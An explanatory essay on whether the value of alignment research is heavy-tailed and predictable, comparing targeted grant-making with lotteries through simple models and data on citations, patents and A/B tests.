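# Whether the value of alignment research is heavy-tailed and predictable in advance

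## Two ways to fund alignment research and the question that divides them

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and keep pursuing them as the systems grow more capable. It includes mathematical theory, experiments on trained models, and work that looks inside models to find out how they reach their answers. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ teams to do this research. Governments fund some of it, for instance through Britain's AI Security Institute, and philanthropic funders support independent researchers as well as those at universities and non-profit institutes. One of the largest philanthropic funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

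A funder with more plausible applications than money can try to predict which few people or projects will matter most and fund those, which is called *targeting*. A funder that doubts its predictions can instead use *broad spreading*, making many smaller grants with little ranking among them, or a *lottery*, drawing winners at random, usually from applications that have passed a quality check. Which approach does better depends on how unequal the results of research are and whether anyone can predict the best ones.

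### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky made a well-known case for bold philanthropic bets in 2016, while running Open Philanthropy. He suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", like venture capital, in which a few enormous successes, the *hits*, account for a large share of the good and make up for many failures. He was willing to back work with a more than 90% chance of failing if the possible gain was big enough.

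Karnofsky's evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, by one historian's account, was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky conceded that survivorship bias might make such stories misleadingly favorable, since there may be an unknown number of failed gambles for each success. But he added that the donors came from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists, not from a vast crowd. The stories bear on whether hits exist and how large they are, but they don't settle whether anyone could have picked the winners in advance.

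Hits-based giving is something like an extreme form of careful selection, even though it accepts a lot of failure. Karnofsky did not require strong evidence, expert consensus or good odds of success, and put more weight on the judgement of one well-informed person. His ideal grant was one that a trusted specialist badly wanted to make to somebody whose unusual approach few others appreciated. He wanted few people involved in each decision because he thought a compromise among many was defensible but rarely extraordinary. He also believed strongly that some risky projects are much more promising than others, which assumes that funders have some ability to identify them in advance.

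Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of the approach, relies more explicitly on judgement. Staff forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track how accurate the forecasts are. They look for strong track records, because the organisation says one of its most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results. They turn down projects for which they cannot say what success would look like. Coefficient Giving also says that hits are hard to predict, and it suspects that its estimates err towards optimism, which it treats as a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases. *Hits-Based Giving* lists hits, such as early support for David Baker's protein-design laboratory, and disappointments, such as pandemic-preparedness advocacy that led to little new public money. The list cannot show how well the selection works, because it does not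 include a count of all the bets or a comparison with the applications turned away.

Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, disagreed with Ben Pace about targeting in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*. Pace thought that the impact of small groups had become far more unequal since the industrial revolution and that people should shift towards high-variance strategies. Ngo doubted this and favoured a broader, more diverse community over the narrower, more committed one that Pace wanted, partly because many able people do good work inside an institution and could not do it alone.

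He has since changed his mind. He says he used to attribute the successes of early thinkers about AI risk, and of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, to luck, but now attributes them largely to skill. He has lost interest in recruiting a lot of people and hoping that something good comes of it, and aims his outreach at the very best. He was writing about recruitment, but the same reasoning applies to grants. It combines two beliefs: that a few people produce most of the progress, and that the same people will go on doing so. Only the second would let a funder identify those people in advance. Early success is ambiguous evidence for it, because people who enter a field early often know one another, and a whole circle may have been right for one shared reason.

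### Drawing lots

The case for lotteries comes mostly from science at large. In *Research Funding*, the microbiologists Fang and Casadevall (2016) proposed that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, award grants partly by lottery. Reviewers would identify the meritorious applications, and a computer would then draw the winners from that pool at random. If the NIH had money for 10% of applications, the pool might hold the top 20 to 30%. Applicants who lost could enter the next drawing four months later, and each researcher could have only one application in a drawing.

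The design follows from Fang and Casadevall's view that reviewers can weed out infeasible or badly conceived proposals but cannot rank the good ones, and that a breakthrough often becomes recognisable only after it has happened. They therefore advise searching as widely as possible.

In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019), a simulation study, the philosopher of science Shahar Avin found that random selection outperforms peer review when a field is large and reviewers can judge only work close to what they already know. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin 2018) proposes a partial lottery. Funders would accept proposals of known high merit (about 10%), reject those of known low merit (50 to 60%), and draw lots among the rest, including those whose merit nobody can judge. They would also fund researchers of proven exceptional talent outright,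 and would not use lotteries for work that depends on a rare ability. By 2018, three funders in New Zealand and Germany were using random selection in schemes meant to encourage novel ideas (Avin 2018, *Mavericks and Lotteries*).

Lottery advocates also rely on some judgement, so the disagreement is over whether judgement still works among the applications that pass a quality check. Part of the case for lotteries is unrelated to finding the best research. Fang and Casadevall call fairness the main advantage of their scheme, and *Funding Research Randomly* (2026), a comparison of peer review with pure and modified lotteries, treats selecting the best applications as one aim alongside cost, impartiality and fairness. A funder could reasonably accept a lottery for those other reasons while believing that it finds fewer hits.

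### Value before and after the fact

The *value* of a piece of research is the difference that funding it makes to the outcome the funder cares about. In his earlier essay, Ngo argued that success is often distributed very differently from impact because successful people and companies can be replaced, as Leibniz could have replaced Newton and MySpace could have replaced Facebook. A researcher can collect a large share of a field's citations and still make little difference if a rival was a month behind. Citations, prizes and later adoption are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for value, but they mostly measure success. Value can also be negative, which is why Coefficient Giving asks how much damage a project might do if it proved badly misguided.

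A quantity is *heavy-tailed* when a few cases hold a large share of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed, but human height is not, since no one is as tall as a hundred other people combined. Some quantities are more heavy-tailed than others, and a convenient measure is the share held by the top 1% or 10% of cases.

One example, which Karnofsky used and Coefficient Giving still uses, separates two senses of value. Suppose a grant of $1 million has one chance in ten of averting 5,000 early deaths, and will otherwise achieve nothing. Its *ex ante* value, on the best forecast available before the money goes out, is 500 deaths prevented. Its *ex post* value, as things turn out, will be either 0 or 5,000 and never 500. (Avin calls the same pair merit and impact.)

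Out of a hundred such grants, about ten will end up holding all the value, yet nobody had any reason beforehand to prefer one to another. Results can therefore be very unequal even when prospects are equal. So funders also need to know about *predictability*, which is how closely forecasts made before funding track the value that grants turn out to have, especially among the best ones.

### Four cases

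In an invented example, a funder has a hundred applications for $1 million each and enough money for twenty. The applications would prevent an average of 500 deaths each. If value is heavy-tailed, each project prevents either 5,000 deaths or none. If it is also predictable, a good forecaster can find twenty applications with a 40% chance of success each, while the other eighty have a 2.5% chance each. If value is thin-tailed, twenty applications would prevent 600 deaths each and the other eighty would prevent 475 each.

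| Case | Expected total if the funder picks twenty | Expected total if it draws twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail, predictable | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy tail, unpredictable | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Thin tail, predictable | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Thin tail, unpredictable | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the value of research is heavy-tailed and forecasts are good, choosing what to fund produces four times as much value as drawing lots, and a funder should spend freely on better judgement. Karnofsky, Coefficient Giving and Ngo, in his current view, all place themselves near this case.

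If a funder can't forecast which projects will succeed, ranking them is wasted effort. Fang and Casadevall think funders are roughly in this position when choosing among good applications. The funder can still improve its odds by making more grants. Twenty grants, each with a 10% chance of a hit, leave a 12% risk of no hits. Forty grants of half the size would cut that risk to about 1.5% and double the expected number of hits, but only if half the money is enough to do the work. Much of the case for spreading money broadly depends on that condition.

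If the tails are thin, good forecasts raise the value of the funded research by only a fifth, and the cost of choosing can cancel most of that gain. Avin cites an estimate, from a survey of applicants to Australia's main medical research funder in March 2012, that they had spent 550 working years on their proposals, time worth 14% of the funding budget. A lottery with a quality check would still need applications, though they could be shorter. If nobody can forecast even the small differences, the cheapest and fairest procedure is good enough.

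A lottery never beats picking in this table, so any advantage it has must come from lower costs, more variety over many rounds, or a panel whose forecasts are worse than chance. The last is a real possibility. A panel that avoided the twenty promising but odd-looking applications and chose from the other eighty would have an expected total of 2,500, a quarter of the lottery's. Fang and Casadevall worry about something like this because they think fierce competition for grants makes reviewers and applicants more cautious.

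### When the forecast is made, and of what

Evidence about predictability comes from forecasts made at several stages of research. Grant panels make them before the work begins, and journal referees make them when it is finished. Later forecasts use a paper's citations in its first two years to predict its citations after ten years.

Predicting which projects will become hits gets easier as they progress, for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's skill. Suppose half of all projects produce a result, other researchers take up a quarter of those results, and four-fifths of the ones taken up become hits. A project's chance of becoming a hit is then 10% at the start, 20% once it has a result, and 80% once others have begun to use that result. A funder has to decide at the start, but much of the published evidence concerns the later stages.

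Some of the missing information does not exist at the start. In Avin's example from the history of DNA, Erwin Chargaff's experiment changed how scientists valued the one by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase, which in turn affected the significance of James Watson and Francis Crick's work. A funder can partly avoid this problem by waiting, though somebody still has to fund the first attempt. Coefficient Giving increased its support for a movement to allow more housing after the early activists had proved credible, and the NIH judges its in-house scientists on their recent work.

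Funders also tend to see outcomes only for the applications they accepted. This produces *range restriction*, where forecasts look less correlated with outcomes because the data leave out the cases that the forecasts had already ruled out. Part of Fang and Casadevall's argument rests on grants that reviewers had scored in the top fifth, where the scores barely tracked later productivity. These data are evidence about how well reviewers rank applications near the top, which is where a lottery would replace their ranking, but they cannot show that reviewers would fail to tell the top fifth from the bottom. A lottery would also produce better evidence. *Funding by lottery* (Barnett, 2016) makes this point to agencies considering one, but warns that meaningful differences may take a decade or more to appear.

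It also matters whether a funder is forecasting the success of a person, a project or a whole research area, because skill at one need not carry over to another. Karnofsky preferred to back strong leaders and attach few conditions. Baker was already a leader in his field when Coefficient Giving first funded him in 2017, but his plan to apply machine learning to protein design was doubtful. Avin's simulation treats all scientists as equally able, and he says its results do not extend to funders that choose people over projects, such as the Wellcome Trust. A funder could therefore believe without contradiction that track records are informative even if project rankings are close to noise.

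Another weakness of project forecasts is that researchers may not do what they proposed. In *leogao's Shortform*, a thread by the alignment researcher Leo Gao, one person replies that grant proposals often feel "very fake" because the plan is only a current best guess and it would be silly to stick to it rigidly. Gao himself emphasizes the research area. He thinks research impact is extremely long-tailed and that most well-executed work is useless because it went in the wrong direction.

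Gao has asked historians of AI and other sciences whether anyone can recognise the right direction early. One possibility he describes is that work that might overturn a field's assumptions is recognisable from the start as high-risk and high-reward, so a funder can back it directly. Another is that most such shifts come from attempts at small improvements that happen to uncover something deeper, in which case a funder who backed only the obvious long shots would miss most of them.

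## What models say about choosing and drawing lots

The four cases above assume that the tail is either heavy or thin and that forecasts are either good or useless. Most funders' forecasts are probably a little better than guessing. A model in which tail heaviness and forecast accuracy can both vary shows how useful such weak forecasts are.

### Weak forecasts and heavy tails

Suppose a project's value is V = exp(sZ), where Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. V is then log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and s sets how unequal the projects are. At s = 0.5, a project one standard deviation above the median is worth 1.6 times the median project, and the top 10% of projects hold 22% of all value. At s = 2, such a project is worth 7.4 times the median, and the top 10% hold 76%.

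A panel gives each application a score F, which also follows a standard normal distribution and has a correlation of r with Z. The correlation can range from 0, where the scores are noise, to 1, where they predict Z perfectly. Then Z = rF + √(1 − r²)E, where E is everything the panel could not foresee.

1. An application with score F has an expected value of exp(rsF) times a constant that is the same for all applications. A higher score always means a higher expected value, so the funder should work down from the top.
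2. To fund a share q of the applications, the funder sets a cutoff at −Φ⁻¹(q), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution lying below x. For q = 10% the cutoff is 1.28.
3. The value sitting at each score is the number of applications there times their expected value. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(rsF) gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved from 0 to rs. The share of value above the cutoff is the area of the shifted curve above it, which is Φ(rs + Φ⁻¹(q)).

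A lottery that funds a share q of applications captures, on average, a share q of their total value. The table below shows the value captured by a funder with money for 10% of applications, as a multiple of what a lottery among all applicants would capture. The third column shows Fang and Casadevall's partial lottery, which draws from the top 30% of applications.

| Inequality (s) | Forecast (r) | Draw among the top 30% | Fund the top 10% |
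|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

The formula depends only on r multiplied by s, so a heavier tail raises the value of a forecast just as greater accuracy does. A poor forecast in a very unequal field (1.9) is worth more than a fairly good one in a more equal field (1.5). In this model, a heavy tail therefore favors choosing by forecast over drawing lots, and is not by itself a reason to hold a lottery.

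In the model, foresight can also look worse than it is. At s = 2 and r = 0.2, the funder misses more than three-quarters of the projects in the top 1%, but a lottery would miss 90% of them. Ordinary correlations are misleading too, because r is the correlation between scores and the logarithm of value. At s = 2, the scores of a panel with r = 0.5 have a correlation of only 0.14 with value itself, since a few enormous results dominate the calculation. Someone who compared those scores with raw outcomes might conclude that the panel was nearly useless, although its choices are worth almost four times a lottery's.

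These results depend on the assumptions that all projects cost the same and do some good, and that nobody else would have funded them. The projects' values must also add up, which would not be true of two groups racing to solve the same problem. The panel's scores must be as informative about extraordinary projects as about ordinary ones, with errors that have thin tails on the logarithmic scale, and assessment must use no resources. Lotteries look better when some of these assumptions fail.

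### Panels that prefer the typical

Suppose a funder receives 100 applications and can fund ten. Ninety are safe projects worth 1 each. The other ten are odd, and one of them will be worth 200 and the rest nothing, but nobody can tell which one.

A panel that funds only safe projects gets a value of 1 per grant. A lottery gets 2.9 on average, because the 100 projects are worth 290 in total. A funder who can recognise the ten odd projects, but knows nothing more about them, funds them all and gets 20 per grant.

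If asked whether a safe project or an odd one would achieve more, the panel in this example would be right 90% of the time. Its mistake is to rank projects by their most likely result, or by their chance of achieving anything, when the funder's total depends on the average result. Ranking by average result gives the same order as those rankings in the log-normal model, but the opposite order here. A record of accurate forecasts is therefore weak evidence of good funding decisions unless it covers the rare large successes.

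A funder that tried both the panel and the lottery for a few years would probably conclude, wrongly, that the panel was better. A lottery that draws ten projects has only a 10% chance of including the valuable one. In the other 90% of rounds it yields at most 10, which is what the safe panel gets every time.

A lottery beats the panel only if the odd projects are in the draw. If the quality check removes them for being implausible, the lottery draws only from safe projects and gets 1 per grant, the same as the panel. Avin's design avoids this by putting proposals that nobody can judge into the pool. But the best policy in the example is to target the odd class, so the case for a lottery depends on the funder being unable or unwilling to do that.

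### What choosing costs

Assessment takes money and time that could have gone to research. In the first row of the table, choosing produces 1.19 times (before rounding) as much value as a lottery, so the advantage disappears if assessment uses 16% of the budget and the lottery is free. For s = 2, the break-even share is 47% with the weaker forecast and 74% with the better one. Application costs of 14% of the budget, as in Australia, would cancel most of the gain in the first case and little of it in the others.

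But applicants choose how much work to put into their proposals, and Gross and Bergstrom (2019) modelled that choice in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. They cite a survey of leading American universities in which academics spent 19% of their research time preparing grant proposals.

In the model, each scientist has a research idea of some value and decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal takes more time away from research, though better ideas are easier to write up. Scientists keep improving their proposals until the added chance of a grant no longer justifies the effort. Some of that effort sharpens their ideas, and the rest is wasted.

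As the share of applications that win funding falls, the funded projects get better, but in Gross and Bergstrom's worked examples the waste from preparing proposals grows faster than the value of the funded projects. In the extreme case of perfect reviewers and a single award, applicants waste as much value as the award creates. If winning a grant also brings promotion or prestige, scientists will work harder on proposals, and the programme can leave science worse off than having no programme at all.

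In a partial lottery, applicants compete only to enter the draw. If the draw funds one qualifier in three, a place in it is worth a third as much as a grant, so applicants cut their effort in proportion. Gross and Bergstrom proved that the net gain per grant depends on the share of applications that qualify, not on the share that win. A lottery that admits 45% of applicants and funds 15% yields the same gain per grant as a competition that funds 45%. However, the average project it funds is less valuable than in a competition that funds 15%.

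Two reforms fit Gross and Bergstrom's view that competition drives the effort researchers put into applications. In 2012, two divisions of the US National Science Foundation moved to a two-stage application, partly to save work, but applicants' total workload barely fell and the Foundation later dropped the scheme. Australia's medical research funder halved the length of its application in 2014, but researchers spent more time on it than before. Gross and Bergstrom call these cases anecdotes, and at the time of writing they knew of no direct comparison between competitions and partial lotteries.

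However, their worked examples have thin tails. In the main one, the best idea is worth only four times as much as the worst. With perfect reviewers and no prestige, no successful applicant in the model wastes more than the value of the weakest funded project. The maximum share of value wasted therefore depends on how far the average funded project exceeds the weakest one. For the log-normal values above, with 10% of applications funded, waste could consume up to 77% of the value of the funded research at s = 0.5, but no more than 23% at s = 2.

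If the median project is worth 1, then at s = 2 a competition that funds the top 10% leaves science at least 43 units better off per grant, while a lottery among the top 30% leaves it at most 23 units better off. At s = 0.5, if waste is as high as the model allows, the two methods are almost equal, at 0.56 and 0.55. The effort spent on applications is therefore a serious argument for lotteries when good projects are similar in value, but a weaker one when a few projects are worth far more than the rest and reviewers can identify them. Real reviewers make mistakes, so selection would be worth less than in the model, but applicants would also gain less from polishing their proposals. Gross and Bergstrom found that noisy review discourages the strongest applicants from overinvesting in their proposals.

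### When the errors have heavier tails than the value

Some of the projects a panel scores highest are excellent, and others are badly overrated. If large scoring errors are more common than large successes, the very top of the ranking will consist mostly of overrated projects.

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa model a rating as the sum of true value V and an independent error X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people select hard on it. If the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than that of V, then as the rating required for selection rises, the average value of what is selected first rises and then falls back to the average of the whole pool, because what clears a very high bar does so through large errors. If X has a thin tail, for example because the errors follow a bell curve, average value keeps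 rising with the bar.

They had alignment research in mind, where V is the quality of an alignment plan and X is the human rater's error. They did not claim to know how heavy the tail of either distribution is.

In a variation on the log-normal model, with s = 2 and r = 0.5, 2% of applications impress the panel for reasons unrelated to their value and so outrank all the others. A funder with money for 10% of applications loses little, since its choices are still worth 3.6 times a lottery's instead of 3.9. But a funder with money for only 2% funds nothing except those applications and does no better than a lottery, when its choices would otherwise have been worth 7.3 times a lottery's. If the second funder can't recognise those applications, it can recover about half of the loss by drawing lots among the top 5%, which is worth 4.2 times a lottery among all applications.

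So heavy-tailed error is a reason to use a moderate quality check followed by a lottery among those who pass, rather than a lottery among everyone. If the errors are independent, even the strictest selection does no worse than random choice, apart from the resources it uses.

Independence is a strong assumption, as Thomas and Kwa acknowledge. One critic of their post objected that a persuasive enough plan could mislead its judge systematically rather than randomly. Applicants who learn what a panel likes may cause such errors. The discussion of the post also includes a counterexample in which the rater judges exceptional plans perfectly and makes large errors only about ordinary ones. Ordinary plans are so numerous that the overrated ones still crowd out the exceptional ones at the top of the list.

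### When research can do harm

In the log-normal model, every project does at least a little good. But some alignment research might do harm, for instance by helping companies build more powerful systems before anyone can control them.

Suppose a panel can forecast how much a project will matter but not whether its effect will be good or bad. If 60% of projects do good and 40% do equally large amounts of harm, picking and a lottery each produce a fifth of the benefit they would if every project did good, and the ratio between them stays the same. If the odds are even, the average benefit of both methods is zero, however heavy the tail. If only 40% do good, the average project is harmful. Picking the most consequential projects at s = 2 and r = 0.5 then does 3.9 times as much damage as a lottery, and the funder should fund nothing.

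The example of safe and odd projects is just as sensitive to harm. If one of the nine worthless odd projects does harm of 200, the odd class is worth nothing on average, the lottery gets 0.9 per grant, and the timid panel does best, with 1. A funder that bets on unusual projects therefore needs reason to think its failures will be harmless. A lottery offers no protection by itself, because only the quality check can remove dangerous projects, and that check depends on the same judgement the lottery was supposed to replace.

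### Many small trials

In the models so far, the funder chooses once and accepts the result. A company testing new products can instead try an idea cheaply and drop it if it fails. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies how such a company should divide its users among tests. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed version of its product to some users, chosen at random, and the existing version to others. More users make a test more precise, but the company has a limited number of them, so it can run a few large tests or many small ones.

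The models' results depend on the tail index α, which describes how quickly large effects become rare. When x is large, the share of ideas with effects larger than x falls roughly as x to the power −α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. About 6% of the ideas that exceed x also exceed 2x if α is 4, compared with 45% if α is 1.15.

The paper's preliminary version gives a rough argument for why the dividing line is α = 3. Suppose a company adopts only ideas whose measured effect is several standard errors above zero. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a test, shrinks with the square root of the number of users, n, so a small test can detect only very large effects. The value of the ideas above a detection threshold falls as the threshold to the power −(α − 1), so the value of a test grows as n to the power (α − 1)/2. At α = 2, halving a test keeps 71% of its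 value, so two half-sized tests are worth 1.4 times one full test. At α = 4, halving it keeps only 35%, so the company should put its users into one test.

The preliminary version of *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) used data from 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with about 20 million users in a typical test. It estimated a tail index of 1.15 for the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) used a similar figure of 1.31. A later draft, quoted in the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, attributes 74.8% of Bing's past gains to the top 2% of ideas.

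Azevedo and colleagues advised testing more ideas with fewer users each. In the 2018 version of their paper, they estimated that running 20% more experiments with the same total number of users would raise expected profits by 18.49%. In the later draft, they estimated a 17.05% gain in productivity. They thought Bing could find the extra ideas just by no longer filtering them before testing. Engineers at Bing had said that "we are poor at assessing the value of ideas". According to Bytepawn's *Real-world experiments*, one change whose value nobody had recognised raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States.

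This result differs from that of the log-normal model, in which a heavy tail makes early judgement more valuable, because the two models make different assumptions. Azevedo and colleagues deliberately chose parts of Bing where engineers regarded the ideas as about equally promising, which amounts to setting r near 0, and asked how to test them. In both models the gain comes from finding the outliers, which the funder does by judgement beforehand and the company does by testing.

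Very small tests work at Bing because their errors follow a bell curve while the effects of ideas have a heavy tail. An enormous measured effect is therefore almost certainly real, so Azevedo and colleagues advise companies to discount such results only slightly and small positive ones heavily. The dazzled panel is the opposite case, and a funder of research can't assume that the errors in its early evidence will follow a bell curve.

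The results also varied with the measure. Two long-run measures of how much people used Bing had estimated tail indices of 4 and 3.79, in the range that favours large tests, although the estimates were imprecise. Engineers considered these measures more important but found them extremely hard to move. A funder of alignment research also cares about a distant outcome that it can barely observe, so the long-run measures may be the closer parallel. Azevedo and colleagues warned against extending their estimates to newer products or to entirely different fields.

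The share of value held by the top projects also doesn't determine which side of the line a field is on. A log-normal distribution is on the large-test side even at s = 2, where the top 10% hold 76% of the value, because the probability of its most extreme outcomes eventually falls faster than any inverse power of their size. The result for very small tests depends only on those extremes.

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) found that running many small trials is the best strategy over a wide range of conditions even when the effects of ideas follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, provided that tests cost nothing to set up and untested ideas are plentiful. When the tail is thin, Azevedo and colleagues' argument for a few large tests applies only if users are scarce enough. The supply of ideas and the fixed cost of trying one can therefore matter as much as the tail.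 Research has higher fixed costs than these tests, because a scientist can't do a thousandth of a project.

### Small grants first

A research funder can imitate this approach by making small first grants, then larger ones to the most promising projects. Whether the first grants are worthwhile depends on how much they cost and how much the funder learns from them.

Suppose a funder has 1,000 applications and enough money for 100 full grants. It draws 460 applications at random and gives each a pilot grant costing a tenth of a full one. This leaves enough money for 54 full grants, or to complete 60 of the pilot projects. The pilots raise the correlation between forecasts and the logarithm of value from 0.2 to 0.5. Projects that stop after the pilot produce nothing. The table gives the total value as a multiple of the average project's value.

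| Inequality (s) | Lottery for 100 full grants | Choose 100 at the start (r = 0.2) | 460 random pilots, then choose 60 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 119 | 88 |
| 2 | 100 | 189 | 207 |

With the heavier tail, staged funding beats an immediate choice even though the funder draws the first round by lot, and using the weak forecast to choose the pilots would do better still. With the thinner tail, staged funding does worse than a plain lottery, because the better projects are not good enough to make up for the 400 abandoned pilots. Staged funding also depends on the pilots improving the forecast. If the forecast's correlation is still only 0.2 after the pilots, the total at s = 2 falls from 207 to 108.

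Staged funding is attractive when early work is cheap and produces results soon. It suits an idea that researchers can try in a few months better than a theory that may take ten years to show its worth. A pilot might also favour conventional projects, if they produce a presentable result in six months and unusual ones don't. The second round would then repeat the timid panel's mistake with more money.

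The ability to stop also limits some kinds of harm. The average idea tested at Bing slightly worsened the search engine's main measure, but the company could test freely because it adopted only the ideas that helped. A research funder can likewise refuse a second grant to a project that has begun to look dangerous, though it can't withdraw a harmful idea published under the first grant.

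## How unequal the results of research are

In the log-normal model above, the gain from choosing well depends on s, which sets how unequal projects are. Nobody can measure the value of research directly, but there are good measurements of several proxies, including citations, patent royalties and company values. Some of these proxies are much more concentrated in the top cases than others.

### Measured shares

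*Making AI citations count with Asta* (Atmakuri, Singh and Downey, 2025) counted citations made by papers published between March and September 2025. The most-cited 10% of papers in the set received 49.7% of the citations, and the top 1% received 23.2%. The study was about Asta, a literature-search tool from the Allen Institute for AI, so the set contains only papers that Asta had also cited. In a broader version of the set, the top 1% received 18.7%.

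Field differences explain little of this inequality. *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality* (Crespo, Li and Ruiz–Castillo, 2013) attributed only 14% of the inequality among 4.4 million articles to differences in citation habits between 22 fields. Which papers are counted matters more. The top fifth of papers that apply AI across the sciences receive about 80% of those papers' citations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). The top fifth receive only about half at the ten computing conferences in *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025).

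Scientists' career citation totals are less unequal than the citation counts of single papers. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review covering many kinds of work, Daniel and Todd calculated that among scientists with long careers, the top 1% receive 7.2% of citations and the top 10% receive 34%. They simulated these figures from a model that Roberta Sinatra and colleagues had fitted to the careers of 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years. The figures therefore leave out people who left research early, who would make the distribution more unequal.

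For comparison, the top 1% of workers in jobs such as cooking seem to produce about 1.9% of output. That is their share under a bell curve with the standard deviation Daniel and Todd report for those jobs, 32% of the average. Daniel and Todd give the share as 3.7%, which seems to be a mistake. The top 1% of scientists' share of citations is therefore about four times the top 1% of cooks' share of output, rather than twice, as the 3.7% figure would imply.

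Financial returns to inventions are usually more concentrated than citations. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) compared eight data sets in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*. For one, they collected estimates of the value of 772 German inventions whose owners applied for patents in 1977 and paid to keep them until they expired in 1995. The top 10% of inventions accounted for 88% of the estimated value. The table gives this and other shares, along with the s that would produce each top-10% share if the distribution were log-normal.

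| Measure | Top 10% | Top 1% | Equivalent s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers written, long-career scientists | 24% | 4.0% | 0.6 | Daniel and Todd |
| Citations, long-career scientists | 34% | 7.2% | 0.9 | Daniel and Todd |
| Citations made by 2025 papers | 50% | 23% | 1.3 | Atmakuri and colleagues |
| Profits on new drugs | 48–55% | – | 1.2–1.4 | Scherer and colleagues |
| Investments in start-ups | 59–62% | – | 1.5–1.6 | Scherer and colleagues |
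| Royalties on university patents | 84–93% | – | 2.3–2.8 | Scherer and colleagues |
| Value of full-term German patents | 88% | – | 2.5 | Scherer and colleagues |

Funding the top 10% as ranked by a weak forecast (a correlation of 0.2) is worth 1.4 times as much as funding by lottery at s = 0.9, and 2.2 times as much at s = 2.5. The benefit of using such a forecast therefore depends heavily on which row research grants resemble.

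Part of the variation comes from the unit of measurement. Patents cover narrow inventions and have the most unequal values. A drug often relies on several patents, which Scherer and colleagues suggest is one reason drug profits are less unequal. The value of grants would probably also look more unequal if measured per paper than per research programme.

Another part comes from which patents are in the sample. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements*, an article on patent licensing, reports older estimates based on whether owners renewed their patents. In these estimates, the top 10% of patents held about 69% of the value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany. The data include the many patents that owners soon abandoned, yet the German share is well below 88%. But a renewal shows only that a patent was worth more than the fee, so these estimates are weakest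 for the most valuable patents.

Daniel and Todd suspect that tails get heavier in more elite groups because success brings further success. In their table, the top 1% of a group of authors in the journal *Nature* received 26% of the citations to work published there. The computing conferences, which also select their papers, fit this idea less well. A funder therefore can't assume that the applications that pass a quality check are either more or less unequal than the full set.

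### Log-normal or power law

The main rival to the log-normal distribution is the power law, whose tail Azevedo and colleagues described with the index α (a smaller α means a heavier tail). When the number of cases above each value is plotted on logarithmic axes, a power law gives a straight line and a log-normal gives a curve that bends downwards. In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997) tested three families of curves on full-term German patents and found that the log-normal fitted best, although the most valuable patents alone lay close to the straight line of a power law.

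The two curves are hard to tell apart because a log-normal with a large s bends very slowly. At s = 2.5, its slope corresponds to an α of 0.7 at the edge of the top 10% and 1.1 at the edge of the top 1%. Only about eight of the 772 German patents are in the top 1%, too few to show the bend clearly. Scherer and colleagues estimated an α of 0.87 for 81 of the most valuable patents, which is about what either curve would produce.

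Larger data sets make it easier to tell which curve fits. In Atmakuri and colleagues' set of roughly 400,000 papers, the top 1% received 23.2% of citations. A power law that matches the set's top-10% share predicts 25%, which is much closer than the 15% predicted by a log-normal. But leaving out uncited papers changes these shares, so the good fit may partly reflect how they built the set. Researchers have long disagreed about which curve describes citations, and Daniel and Todd advise against taking any published choice at face value.

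The choice between a log-normal and a power law matters most to a funder that is counting on extremely rare successes. If a power law matches a log-normal with s = 2 at the 90th and 99th percentiles, the best project in 1,000 is worth about 480 times the median under the log-normal and 850 times under the power law. The best in 100,000 is worth about 5,000 times the median under the log-normal and 55,000 times under the power law. No funder has enough grants to check which is right, so an argument that rests on one-in-100,000 outcomes depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

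The curve also determines whether a larger portfolio has more predictable results. If α is 1 or less, a power law has no finite average, so the average of a growing portfolio never settles down. Eventually a hit is big enough to change it. Scherer and colleagues estimated an α below 1 for the most valuable cases in every data set except the two on drugs. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) concluded that the overall results of even a large number of projects vary substantially. They advised governments to judge technology programmes by their few big successes and not to count numerous failures against them.

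A log-normal distribution has a finite average, but a typical funder could hardly tell it apart from a distribution without one. At s = 2, the average of 100 randomly chosen projects has a standard error of 73% of the true average, and reducing that to 10% would take more than 5,000 projects. At s = 0.9, it would take about 125. If results are as unequal as patent values, a hundred past grants are therefore poor evidence of a funder's skill.

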